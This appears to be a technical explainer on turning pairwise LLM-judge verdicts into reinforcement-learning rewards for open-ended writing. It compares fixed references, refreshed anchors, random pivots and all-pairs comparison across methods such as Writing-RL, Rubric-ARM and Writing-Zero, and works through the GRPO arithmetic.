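# Fixed reference texts or rival samples: two ways to reward open-ended writing by pairwise comparison

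## How a judgment between two texts becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, and a program or a second model scores it. This score is the reward. An update to the policy's weights then makes highly rewarded answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the final answer against a known one or run the code against tests. No such check exists for an essay, a story or a research report. Many training recipes of 2025 and 2026 therefore use a judge, a language model that reads two texts written for the same prompt and decides which is better. Depending on the recipe, the policy's text is compared with a reference that existed before training began or with another text that the policy has just written.

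### Why a judge, and why a comparison

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) places language tasks on a spectrum, with mathematics and code at one end, question answering with loosely structured answers in the middle, and creative writing and dialogue, whose quality depends on what readers prefer, at the other end. Research reports are a mixed case. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to search the web and write up what they find. A program can test whether a cited page supports a claim, but coverage, organisation and clarity are matters of judgment. Travel planning, one of the tasks in *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is also mixed, because a plan can meet the budget and still suit the traveller poorly.

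People also disagree with each other about which of two texts is better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), researchers on the project picked the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Those summaries were shorter than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a long report gives readers much more to disagree about.

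The judge is often a general-purpose model working from a written instruction. Under one such instruction, printed in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge receives a question, the policy's answer and a high-quality reference answer. It must identify what the question requires, compare the two answers on those requirements, and avoid favouring an answer for its position or length. Methods differ in how they turn the verdict into a reward. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the policy's text 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. In *Writing-Zero*, the judge scores each text from 0 to 10, and the reward depends on which score is higher.

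Pointwise scoring, in which the judge grades one text at a time, is simpler than pairwise comparison, but the grades bunch together. Xie and colleagues first had a judge mark each criterion of a report as unmet, partly met or met, and the total was near the maximum in about half of cases. They suspect that a judge tends to give high marks when it has nothing to compare against. Zhang and colleagues found that scores clustered between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, a problem they call discriminative collapse.

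A finer grading scale does not necessarily help. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade answers from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 values, and two answers to the same prompt received the same grade in 67% of pairs. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, grading one answer at a time left 59.8% of the pairs tied, while asking the same model directly which answer was better left 3.9% tied. When the grades tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, the model almost always picked a side in the direct comparison, with 78.5% accuracy. Landesberg studied how to choose the best of several finished answers, not how to train a model, and the advantage of comparison did not hold in every stricter test with four candidates.

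*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a similar result on descriptions with a known numerical value. The stronger of its two judges ranked more accurately than the weaker one but graded less accurately, because its grades clustered at 0 and 9. Half of the pairs derived from those grades were ties, compared with 2.7% of those derived from its rankings. Using a better judge may therefore not prevent grades from clustering.

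### From rewards to an update: GRPO

Most of the recipes build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, about the same size as the policy, to predict the expected reward, and compares each answer's reward with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and instead draws several answers to the same prompt, using their average reward as the expected reward.

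1. The policy writes a group of G samples for one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
2. A judge, a reward model or a checking program gives each sample a reward, r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each sample's reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the sample's advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).
5. The update makes every token of a sample more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size. A clipping rule limits how far one step can move the policy, and a penalty holds it near an earlier copy of itself.

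Under this formula, the advantages in a group always add up to zero, so one sample's advantage can rise only if another's falls. If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the judge's verdicts on that prompt. When this happens on nearly all prompts, the reward has saturated.

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) also points out that adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the formula's result. In a group of two, the better sample always receives +1 and the other −1, so grades of 0.90 and 0.80 produce exactly the same update as grades of 0.85 and 0.84. Bunched grades are harmful because the division stretches a difference of one hundredth, which may be no more than the judge's noise, into a full-sized update.

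Implementations differ in small ways that matter when checking the arithmetic. Vojnovic and Yun divide by G when computing the standard deviation, while other code divides by G − 1, which makes all advantages somewhat smaller. *OR Else* (2026) gives a version with a small floor on the standard deviation to avoid division by zero.

### What a verdict can and cannot carry

The usual way to connect comparisons with quality is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from statistics. It assumes that every text has a quality score and that the chance of one text beating another depends only on the difference d between their scores, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out:

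P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = quality of A − quality of B

Two texts of equal quality each win half the time. If A is one unit better than B, and B is one unit better than C, then A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C equally often. A beats C 88% of the time, which follows from the other two figures because quality is measured on a single scale, so A is two units better than C.

Real judges differ from this description in at least two ways. One is position bias, the tendency to favour a text because of its place in the order. Jia and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs of texts in both orders, so the better text came first exactly half the time. The model still gave the first text the higher score in about 60% of cases. The common remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped and combine the answers, which doubles the number of judgments needed.

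Intransitivity means that verdicts form a cycle. Suppose a judge reads three reports on the same question. It prefers A to B because A covers more ground, B to C because B is better organised, and C to A because C has better evidence. No set of quality scores can reproduce those verdicts, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Real reports also differ on several dimensions at once, and Xie and colleagues suspect that this is one reason why they saw no improvement when they tried training directly on preferred and rejected reports.

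When a judge's preferences form a cycle, the rewards depend on which comparisons the recipe makes. Suppose the judge prefers report A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the recipe compares every pair, each report wins once and loses once, so all three receive the same reward. If it uses A as the only reference, C beats A and B loses to it, so C receives a higher reward than B even though the judge prefers B to C.

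### Four choices for the other text

Comparison with a fixed reference predates these recipes. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons between summaries, using the Bradley–Terry formula, and set its zero point so that the human-written reference summaries scored 0 on average. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate. During training, however, the reward was still a pointwise score. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compared each model's answers to 500 prompts with those of one baseline model, GPT-4-0314, in both orders. Such baselines become outdated. The benchmark AlpacaEval began with OpenAI's Davinci-003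 and moved to GPT-4 Turbo in its second version, as *NILE* (2024) recounts. A fixed reference used in training has the same problem, and the model being compared with it improves during training.

The recipes of 2025 and 2026 use four designs.

- A fixed anchor is a reference text that exists before training and that nobody rewrites as the policy changes. In *QUEST* another model writes one reference report per task, and every sample for that task meets it. Lei and colleagues store several references of rising quality for each prompt and move up to a better one after a win. These are fixed anchors too, since all of them date from before training.
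- A refreshed anchor is a text that the current policy writes anew at each step. In one variant that Zhang and colleagues tested, the policy produces it by always choosing the likeliest next token, while the samples come from a more random choice of tokens.
- A pivot is one member of the group that serves as the reference for all the others. *Writing-Zero* picks it at random.
- Comparison across the group has no single reference. In an all-pairs comparison every sample meets every other, and its reward is its share of wins. A tournament plays only some of those matches, ranks the samples by the results and turns the ranks into rewards.

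Only the fixed anchor stays the same throughout training. The refreshed anchor, the pivot and the rivals within a group all come from the current policy and change whenever it does. A win over a fixed anchor therefore means much the same in the last week of training as in the first, provided the judge has not changed, whereas a win over a rival shows only that one sample is better than another from the same policy.

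The designs also differ in how many comparisons they need. For a group of eight texts, a fixed anchor requires eight comparisons and a pivot requires seven. A refreshed anchor also requires seven if it is one of the eight. Comparing all pairs takes 28, and the tournament that Zhang and colleagues chose takes 14. Judging each pair in both orders doubles these numbers. Evaluating long reports can take substantial time. In *QUEST*, scoring a single sample against its rubric took about four minutes on average and up to half an hour.

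### Four texts, two rewards

Suppose the policy has written four essays, A, B, C and D, in clearly descending order of quality, and the judge makes no mistakes. The fixed anchor is better than D and worse than the other three. A win over it earns 1 and a loss 0. Under all-pairs comparison A wins three of its three matches, B two, C one and D none. GRPO then gives these advantages, with the standard deviation computed by dividing by four:

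| Essay | Reward against fixed anchor | Advantage | All-pairs win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 1.34 |
| B | 1 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0.58 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

The anchor only separates D from the rest. The update therefore encourages C, a middling essay, as much as A, the best, and discourages D as strongly as it encourages the other three combined. All-pairs comparison ranks all four, and it discourages C even though C is better than the anchor. A tournament that found the correct order would give the same rewards as all pairs under the formula Zhang and colleagues use, in which the top rank receives 1, the bottom rank 0 and the others evenly spaced values between. A pivot splits the group much as an anchor does, but the split depends on the pivot's own rank. With B as the pivot, A wins and C and D lose.

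How much the policy learns from a fixed anchor depends on how the anchor's quality compares with that of the samples. If only A beats the anchor, A receives an advantage of 1.73 and the others receive −0.58 each. If all four beat it, or none does, every advantage is zero. Xie and colleagues used reference reports from a stronger teacher model, and the judge preferred them to nearly every early sample, so the rewards collapsed towards zero.

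The final version of *QUEST* keeps the reference but changes how the comparison becomes a reward. The judge scores the sample and the reference side by side on each criterion, and the sample's total is divided by the sum of both totals. A result of 0.5 or more earns the full rubric reward of 1. Below that, the reward falls in steps of 0.25, reaching 0 for anything under 0.425, so a report that comes close to the reference earns partial credit. If the four essays had scored 0.52, 0.48, 0.46 and 0.40, their rewards would have been 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, giving GRPO a different reward for each essay. The coarseness in the table therefore comes from the win-or-lose verdict at least as much as from the fixed reference.

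All-pairs comparison has its own limitations. Four dreadful essays receive the same set of rewards as four brilliant ones, so win rates within a group cannot show whether the policy is improving from one month to the next. With an error-free judge, essay A also gets the same lead over essay B whether it is slightly better or far better. And if the essays are equally good and the judge is guessing, GRPO still assigns full-size advantages unless the judge declares ties. This is because four essays form six pairs, and six wins do not divide evenly among four essays, so some essays always win more than others.

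## Writing-RL: beating stored references that get harder

A fixed reference that suits the policy at the start can become too easy to beat as the policy improves. Lei and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Alibaba designed Writing-RL for long-form writing, and it addresses this problem with its sorted list of references for each prompt.

### Choosing and sorting the references

The starting policies were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each already fine-tuned to imitate the answers in the training set of WritingBench, a benchmark of more than 1,200 writing tasks. Five models answered every training prompt: the starting policy, Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. A grading model built for WritingBench scored each answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria, and the average score determined the answer's rank.

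Lei and colleagues use the same marks to choose training prompts. They drop prompts on which all the stronger models score badly, then keep those with the widest gap between the policy's answer and the best of the others. This leaves 1,500 prompts from each of two datasets. In a test on one dataset, the average gap was 9.16 points on a 100-point scale with this selection and 3.64 without it. With gaps this wide, the policy would rarely win if it faced the best reference from the start. They therefore include the policy's own first answer, usually the weakest in the list, so that it can win early in training.

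### Moving up after a win

One training step runs as follows.

1. The trainer draws 32 prompts and looks up the current reference for each.
2. The policy writes one text per prompt.
3. The judge, Qwen-Plus, compares each text with the reference. A win earns 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0.
4. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) updates the policy with these rewards.
5. For each prompt on which the policy won, the next reference in the list becomes the current one. After a tie or a loss, or at the end of the list, nothing changes.

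Each prompt has its own position in its own list of references, so easy prompts advance faster than hard ones. A prompt needs four wins to reach the fifth reference. About 400 steps of 32 prompts make about 12,800 comparisons, so each prompt comes up about nine times if a run uses 1,500 prompts and about four times if it uses 3,000.

A single win promotes the policy to a harder reference, and no later loss reverses the promotion. If the policy has a 10% chance of beating its current reference on each visit and does not improve, its chance of winning at least once in eight visits is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. A lucky text or a mistake by the judge can therefore move the policy to a reference it is even less likely to beat.

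The rule also spreads comparisons unevenly. If the policy has probability p of beating a reference, that reference stays in use for 1/p visits on average, which is two visits at 50% and ten at 10%. The policy is therefore compared most often with references it seldom beats and less often with those about as good as its own texts, although comparisons between evenly matched texts are the most informative.

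One lucky win does limited damage, because it affects a single prompt and the next promotion requires beating a harder reference. A stricter rule could require two wins in a row. At a 10% win chance, two given visits would then produce a promotion only 1% of the time. But at a 70% win chance, promotion would take 3.5 visits on average instead of 1.4, which is slow for a prompt that comes up between four and nine times. Lei and colleagues don't report testing such a rule, or one that can move a prompt back to an easier reference.

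Promotion also creates a problem specific to PPO. Its second network predicts the reward from the prompt and the policy's text, presumably without access to the reference. After a promotion, the prediction is too high until the network adjusts, so the first texts written against the harder reference look worse than they are. GRPO avoids this because all samples in a group are compared with the same reference. The two algorithms still did about equally well, with average scores of 84.49 for PPO and 84.51 for GRPO on three writing benchmarks.

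### Why the policy's text always comes second

Lei and colleagues always show the reference first, so position bias works against the policy. They describe this as additional learning pressure. Using only one order also halves the number of judgments.

The handicap has roughly the same effect as a slightly better reference. If a judge picks the first of two equal texts 60% of the time, the policy wins 40% of even matches instead of 50%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the same bias lowers a 95% win chance to 93% and a 10% win chance to 7%. The handicap therefore delays saturation a little and makes early wins rarer. It matters less for comparisons within a group, since every sample has the same handicap.

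Judging in only one order saves a modest amount of money. One training run cost $53.50 in judge fees and used eight GPUs for 24 hours, so judging in both orders would have added roughly another $53.50. Writing the references cost more, at $609 in fees, but they only have to be written once. Halving the number of judgments matters more when each one is slow, as with long research reports.

### How good a reference should be

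Lei and colleagues tested how the quality of a reference affects training by switching off the promotions, so that each prompt kept the same reference throughout. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with references from different sources and scored the resulting models on WritingBench.

| Source of the reference | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| Starting policy | 86.80 |
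| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Best available answer | 82.51 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that weak references lead to rapid saturation and halt progress, while very strong ones make wins too rare early in training. The scores support the claim about strong references better than the one about weak references. The policy gained 3.09 points with its own early answers as references, nearly as much as the 3.27 points it gained with Qwen-Plus's answers. Saturation may have set in, but only after most of the improvement.

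With the best available references, the policy ended 1.2 points below its starting score. A plausible cause is that it rarely won, especially since the selected prompts are those on which the best reference is far ahead. However, no measure of spread is reported for this result, and a single run that failed for another reason could give the same result.

*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping group of researchers, suggests that strong references do not always cause this failure. It uses the same reward with one stored reference that never changes. For prompts that ask for a report, the reference is the highest-scoring of three reports, one each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The researchers also select prompts on which the reference is far better than a model's answer. Even so, reinforcement learning alone raised Qwen3-8B from 71.84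 to 78.42 on WritingBench. This may be partly because the creative-writing references, which came from an existing dataset, were easier to beat. The starting policy was also weaker and had more to gain.

WritingBench scores are comparable only within one paper. Lei and colleagues reported a score of 87.23 for the 7-billion-parameter Writing-RL model, but Liu and colleagues later tested it and got 78.20.

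### Which differences exceed the noise

Lei and colleagues report standard deviations over three evaluation runs for several tests. We can roughly judge the gap between two results by comparing it with their combined standard deviation (the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations). The first two rows below use WritingBench scores, and the other three use averages over WritingBench, Creative-Writing-Bench and LongBench-Write.

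| Comparison | Scores | Gap | Combined spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise or pointwise reward | 86.98 and 84.50 | 2.48 | 0.25 |
| Prompts with the widest gap or the hardest prompts | 86.98 and 86.29 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Dynamic schedule or none | 84.49 and 83.41 | 1.08 | 0.44 |
| Dynamic or static schedule | 84.49 and 83.83 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Static schedule or none | 83.83 and 83.41 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

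The gap between pairwise and pointwise rewards is about ten times the spread. The dynamic schedule (the promotion rule described above) is also clearly better than no schedule. Its lead over a static schedule, which splits the prompts into two sets of different difficulty, is about as large as the spread, so three evaluation runs are not enough to establish it. Repeating the evaluation also doesn't account for variation in training, because the same recipe could produce a somewhat different model each time.

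The schedule adds less than reinforcement learning as a whole. The starting policy averaged 82.17, training without a schedule raised this to 83.41, and training with the dynamic schedule raised it to 84.49. On WritingBench alone, the full recipe scored 87.23, only 0.25 points more than training against a single Qwen-Plus reference per prompt. The two WritingBench scores come from separate tests, so the comparison is rough, but a well-chosen fixed reference seems to provide most of the gain on that benchmark.

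The pointwise result also needs a qualification, because the judge in that arm graded each text without seeing a reference. The test therefore changed both whether the judge compared or graded and whether it had a reference to read. Grading each text with the reference in view would have separated the two effects.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with Qwen3-8B and a different judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, again giving the pointwise judge no reference. Under PPO, the pairwise reward led to a score of 78.42 and the pointwise reward to 73.42. Under GRPO, the scores were 77.87 and 75.20. They write that PPO beat GRPO with both rewards, but in their results GRPO scored higher with the pointwise reward. One possible reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the small differences between closely bunched grades, and some of those differences reflect real quality.

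The advantage of pairwise rewards did not extend to reading. LongBench v2 is a set of multiple-choice questions about very long texts, and the starting policy scored 27.6 on it. Lei and colleagues found that training with pointwise rewards raised the score to 31.6 and the full recipe raised it to 31.8.

Writing-RL also tested whether imitating the stored references would help the policy as much. Further imitation training on these texts left the Qwen model's average at 82.00, slightly below where it began, so the references were more useful as texts to beat than as examples to copy.

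Replacing Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge changed the average from 84.49 to 84.30, a difference smaller than the spread. This shows that the gains do not depend on one judge's preferences, although the two judges could share a preference that human readers lack. Qwen-Plus agreed with the majority of five human annotators in 75% of 300 comparisons.

Human annotators compared the models trained with reinforcement learning with their imitation-trained predecessors on 100 prompts. The reinforcement-trained models led by 26 percentage points in one model family and 20 in the other. If annotators judged all 100 prompts for each family, the standard error is at most about 10 points, so the smaller lead is only about two standard errors. This evaluation matters because most of the other tests rely on WritingBench, whose grading model also sorted the references and selected the training prompts.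 However, it only compares models with and without the further training, so it doesn't test whether a fixed anchor is better than another kind of reference.

### How a reference becomes too easy

If all eight samples in a group beat the reference, or all eight lose to it, GRPO gives every sample an advantage of zero, so the comparisons provide no information for training. Suppose that each sample wins with probability p, independently of the others, and that the judge declares no ties. The probability of such a group is then p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which approaches 1 as wins become routine.

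| Win chance p | Chance that all eight verdicts agree | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 10% | 0.188 |
| 0.90 | 43% | 0.090 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 0.048 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 0.010 |

The table also applies to losses. A policy that wins 5% of the time gets unanimous verdicts as often as one that wins 95% of the time, so a reference that is much too strong wastes as many groups as one that is much too weak.

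An average win rate can hide the problem. If the policy wins 95% of the time on half of the prompts and 5% on the other half, it wins 50% of all comparisons, yet two thirds of the groups are unanimous. This is a good reason to adjust the reference separately for each prompt, as Writing-RL does.

The last column shows how strongly the reward responds to quality. In the Bradley–Terry model, p depends on the quality difference d between the text and the reference, and its slope with respect to d is p(1 − p). Raising a text's quality by 0.1 units increases its chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points when p is 0.5, but only by about 0.5 points, roughly a fifth as much, when p is 0.95.

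Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, restores the usual size of the advantages in groups with mixed verdicts. But it enlarges the noise by the same factor as the signal. A reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so the signal-to-noise ratio of a single comparison is proportional to

p(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p)).

This ratio falls by a factor of 2.3 from p = 0.5 to p = 0.95. Averaging over n comparisons reduces the noise only by a factor of √n, so the trainer needs about five times as many comparisons at p = 0.95 to detect the same improvement.

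In a group with seven wins and one loss, each winning text receives an advantage of 0.38 and the losing text receives −2.65. At p = 0.95, 83% of the groups with mixed verdicts have this pattern. If the judge was wrong about the losing text, the strongest training signal in the group discourages a good text. PPO has a similar problem even though it does not need groups. Once its second network correctly predicts a reward of 0.95, a win receives an advantage of only 0.05 and a loss receives −0.95.

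The list of references prevents saturation until it runs out. A policy that beats its current reference 95% of the time will almost certainly win on the next visit and move on. But a policy that already writes better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other two models would reach the end of a list after about four visits and face an easy opponent from then on. Extending the lists requires a writer better than the policy, and few such writers exist for the strongest models.

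### Rubric-ARM: an anchor that follows the policy

A refreshed anchor does not depend on a list of stored references that can run out. Rubric-ARM uses such an anchor. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in the original description, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, that the current policy writes the anchor itself. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, describe Rubric-ARM as having a "reference-anchor" set-up, which could suggest a stored text.

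The method trains one model to write a list of criteria for a prompt and another to judge two texts by those criteria. To train a policy with them, Xu and colleagues first have the policy write one answer by always choosing the most likely next token, then draw several samples from it with more randomness. The judge compares each sample with the first answer twice, once in each order, using the same criteria. The reward is the share of the two verdicts that the sample wins, so it is 0, 0.5 or 1.

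The anchor and the samples come from the same policy, so a sample's chance of beating the anchor does not rise towards 100% just because the policy improves. It stays near 50% as long as the anchor, which is generated by picking the most likely token at each step, is about as good as a typical sample.

Saturation can still occur if the policy becomes so predictable that its samples nearly match the anchor. A judge with position bias may then choose whichever text comes first, in which case every sample wins in one order, loses in the other, and receives 0.5.

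Judging in both orders is practical here because the judge is fast. Rubric-ARM took 33.5 seconds to write the criteria and judge responses for 100 benchmark prompts, while one version of RM-R1, a judge that reasons at length, took 260 seconds. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on tests of instruction following and general helpfulness rose from 46.8 to 55.4 with Rubric-ARM's rewards, and to 52.3 with RM-R1 as the judge. Xu and colleagues varied the judge in this experiment, so it provides no evidence on whether a refreshed anchor is better than a fixed one.

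### Stored reports for research agents

For a research agent, the first stored report can easily be too strong. Xie and colleagues found that nearly all early samples lost to the teacher's report. If a policy wins 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight samples contain no win. The verdicts were also useless for choosing examples for imitation training, because almost none of the policy's reports counted as good.

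A list like Writing-RL's would address this by starting with the policy's own report, but it would require several finished reports per task, each from a full research run. Xie and colleagues instead adopted partial credit, which needs only one report but depends more on the judge's scores.

Liu and colleagues had more success with a stored report, but on an easier task. Their policy only has to write the report, using material that a search has already found, and its whole prompt is limited to 10,000 tokens. On DeepResearchGym, a benchmark for research reports, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's quality score from 5.98 to 6.86. The share of key points that its reports covered rose from 63.78% to 68.84%, but the share that they contradicted rose slightly, from 2.62% to 2.73%. The verdicts may have remained useful because a policy that is given its material cannot fall behind the reference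 through poor searching.

In the full recipe, the policy can also earn a second reward for useful revisions in its reasoning, but only if it beats or ties with the reference. After initial imitation training, this raised the WritingBench score from 82.22 to 83.80. A policy that lost nearly every comparison would rarely earn either reward.

Oddly, the weights can also give a text a lower reward for winning than for losing. The formula multiplies the verdict by 0.25 and the revision score, which runs from −1 to 1, by 0.75. A text that beats the reference but contains only bad revisions therefore receives −0.5, when it would have received 0 for losing.

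Choosing the prompts can also limit unanimous results, and it requires no stored reports. *O-Researcher* (2026) describes a research agent whose judge grades each report individually. Before reinforcement learning, the starting model answers each question eight times, and the recipe discards questions on which all eight answers score high or all eight score low. Reinforcement learning then raised the agent's overall score on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, from 46.24 to 48.48. Because the selection happens only once, a question that was hard enough at first can become too easy later. Writing-RL responds to this by moving to harder references during training, until the policy reaches the last one on the list.

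## Writing-Zero: a random member of the group as the reference

A policy that keeps improving eventually writes better than any stored references. Writing-Zero avoids this problem by taking its reference from the policy's latest samples. Jia and colleagues first trained a judge for creative writing. During policy training, this judge compares every sample in a group with one randomly chosen member of the same group, called the pivot.

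The Writing-Zero paper trains two policies. The first, also called Writing-Zero, starts from Qwen3-32B-Base, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The second, Writing-R1, starts from an in-house model that had already learned to reason and follow instructions by imitating examples. Most of the data is in Chinese.

### Training the judge

The judge also starts from Qwen3-32B-Base. It reads a request and two texts and reaches its verdict in stages.

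1. It writes principles for judging this particular request, which supplement a general list covering instruction following, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness.
2. It compares the two texts on these principles in a written critique.
3. It weights the principles and gives each text an overall score from 0 to 10.

The team began with about 30,000 pairs of texts in which the preferred text was already known. It kept the 10,000 or so in which the preferred text scored well and clearly higher than the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged 1,000 of these pairs in both orders, and the team kept a pair only if Claude chose the preferred text both times. This left 500 pairs, which in both orders gave the judge 1,000 examples to imitate. Claude tended to favour the first text it was shown, but the trained judge favoured the second, even though its examples were balanced between the two orders.

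Reinforcement learning corrected most of this bias. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a tie, and a correct verdict received less if the two scores were under two points apart. Favouring one position did not increase the reward, because the preferred text came first as often as second. The share of verdicts for the first text moved towards 50%, but it still swung from one batch of examples to the next, so the team added a correction. For example, if 60% of the verdicts in a batch favour the first text, a correct verdict for the first text counts 0.8 times as much as usual, and one for the second counts 1.2 times as much. With this correction, the swings were visibly smaller.

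This correction balances the verdicts across a batch, but it doesn't ensure that each verdict is independent of the order of the texts. A judge that favours the first text on some requests and the second on others could still pick the first 50% of the time overall, even though many of its verdicts would change if the two texts swapped places.

The judge's training skipped pairs that the judge got always right or always wrong across repeated attempts, and it ended early once these made up more than 95% of the pairs. On 1,036 test pairs of cultural and creative writing, the trained judge picked the preferred text 57.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 53.0% of the time, and an in-house pointwise reward model 64.7%. Taking the majority of eight verdicts raised the judge's accuracy to 59.2%.

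### One pivot for the whole group

Jia and colleagues call their training algorithm Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO). It replaces the way GRPO calculates advantages.

1. The policy writes a group of samples for a prompt, for instance 16.
2. The trainer picks one of them at random as the pivot.
3. The judge compares every sample with the pivot, once or several times.
4. A sample's reward is +1 if it scores higher than the pivot every time, and −1 otherwise.
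5. The trainer discards the group if too many of the rewards are the same.
6. The rewards of the remaining groups serve directly as advantages. BRPO does not subtract the group's mean or divide by its standard deviation.

The Writing-Zero team first considered using the best sample from an earlier group, or at least a good one, as the reference. It rejected this idea because an improving policy would soon be competing with outdated texts, but it reports no measurements of this problem. The best of 16 earlier samples would be too strong a reference at first and would become too weak only after the policy had improved considerably. If the policy has not changed, a new sample has only a 1 in 17 chance of beating that reference, and half of all new groups of 16 would contain no sample that beats it.

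Jia and colleagues also argue that ranking a whole group from pairwise verdicts would require an additional pointwise reward model. However, counting each sample's wins over the others would be enough. The main obstacle is the number of comparisons, since comparing every pair in a group of 16 takes 120, while comparing one pivot with the rest takes only 15.

On average, a random pivot reproduces the ranking that all-pairs comparison would give. Suppose the judge always prefers the better text. The sample ranked i-th of 16 beats the pivot if the pivot is one of the 16 − i samples below it, so its average advantage over all choices of pivot is

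2 × (16 − i)/16 − 1 = 1 − i/8.

This falls linearly from 0.88 for the best sample to −1 for the worst, just as the all-pairs win rate falls linearly from 1 to 0. The two also correspond when the judge's preferences form a cycle. Any one pivot imposes an arbitrary order on the members of the cycle, but each member is equally likely to be the pivot, so the effect evens out over many groups. The drawback is noise, since in a single group a middling sample receives +1 or −1 depending on which pivot the trainer drew.

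### Do the advantages average zero?

Jia and colleagues say that BRPO's advantages have an expected value of zero and therefore need no normalisation. This is correct for any two different samples if the judge compares them once and never declares a tie. Each is equally likely to be the pivot, so the +1 that the better one earns against the worse balances the −1 that the worse one earns when the roles are reversed. Several details of the rule upset this balance.

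The pivot belongs to the group, so it also receives a reward. It cannot score higher than itself, so it gets −1. In a group of 16, this alone lowers the average advantage to −1/16, or about −0.06.

A tie counts as −1, whichever of the two texts is the pivot. If the judge declares a tie in a fraction t of the pairs, the average advantage of the samples other than the pivot is −t.

Repeated votes can have a much larger effect. Suppose the judge picks the better text in 80% of votes and each vote is independent. With two votes, a sample better than the pivot wins both 64% of the time, and a worse one 4% of the time, so the average chance of a +1 is 34% and the average advantage is −0.32. Jia and colleagues trained one version with two votes. They leave open whether a sample with split votes should receive 0 instead of −1, which would restore the balance.

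A negative average mostly adds noise, because adding the same constant to every advantage does not change the expected direction of the update as long as the samples come from the current policy and no clipping applies. The lack of normalisation matters more within a single group. If the pivot is the best of 16 samples, all 16 receive −1 and the update discourages the best text as strongly as the worst, whereas GRPO would set all 16 advantages to zero.

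Position bias also affects the policy more directly under BRPO than under GRPO. Suppose the pivot always came first and the judge chose the first of two equally good texts 60% of the time. Samples as good as the pivot would then receive an average reward of −0.2. GRPO removes this shift by subtracting the group's mean, but BRPO keeps it. Training a balanced judge therefore reduces the shift in rewards as well as improving accuracy.

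### What the filter removes

BRPO protects against lopsided groups with a filter that discards any group whose average reward is above 0.6 or below −0.6. With w wins among 16 samples, the rewards add up to w − (16 − w) = 2w − 16. The filter therefore discards the group if |2w − 16| is greater than 0.6 × 16 = 9.6, that is, if it has at most 3 wins or at least 13.

If the judge always prefers the better text, a pivot ranked r-th loses to exactly r − 1 samples. The filter then discards the group whenever the pivot ranks 1st to 4th or 14th to 16th. These are 7 of the 16 possible ranks, so 44% of groups are lost, and the policy has to write about 1.8 times as many groups as the update uses. The texts in a discarded group may still be useful, since only the choice of pivot was unlucky. Drawing another pivot from the same group would require 15 new comparisons but no new writing, which could be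 worthwhile when each sample is a long report.

The remaining pivots all rank between 5th and 13th. This changes the average advantage of each sample.

| Rank of the sample | Average advantage without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 9 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| 12 | −0.50 | −0.78 |
| 13 | −0.63 | −1.00 |
| 16 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The four best samples always receive +1, so the policy cannot learn what makes the best one better than the fourth best. Differences in the middle of the group affect the reward more than before. By coincidence, the filter also restores the average of zero in this example, because it removes four strong pivots but only three weak ones, which cancels the effect of the pivot's own −1.

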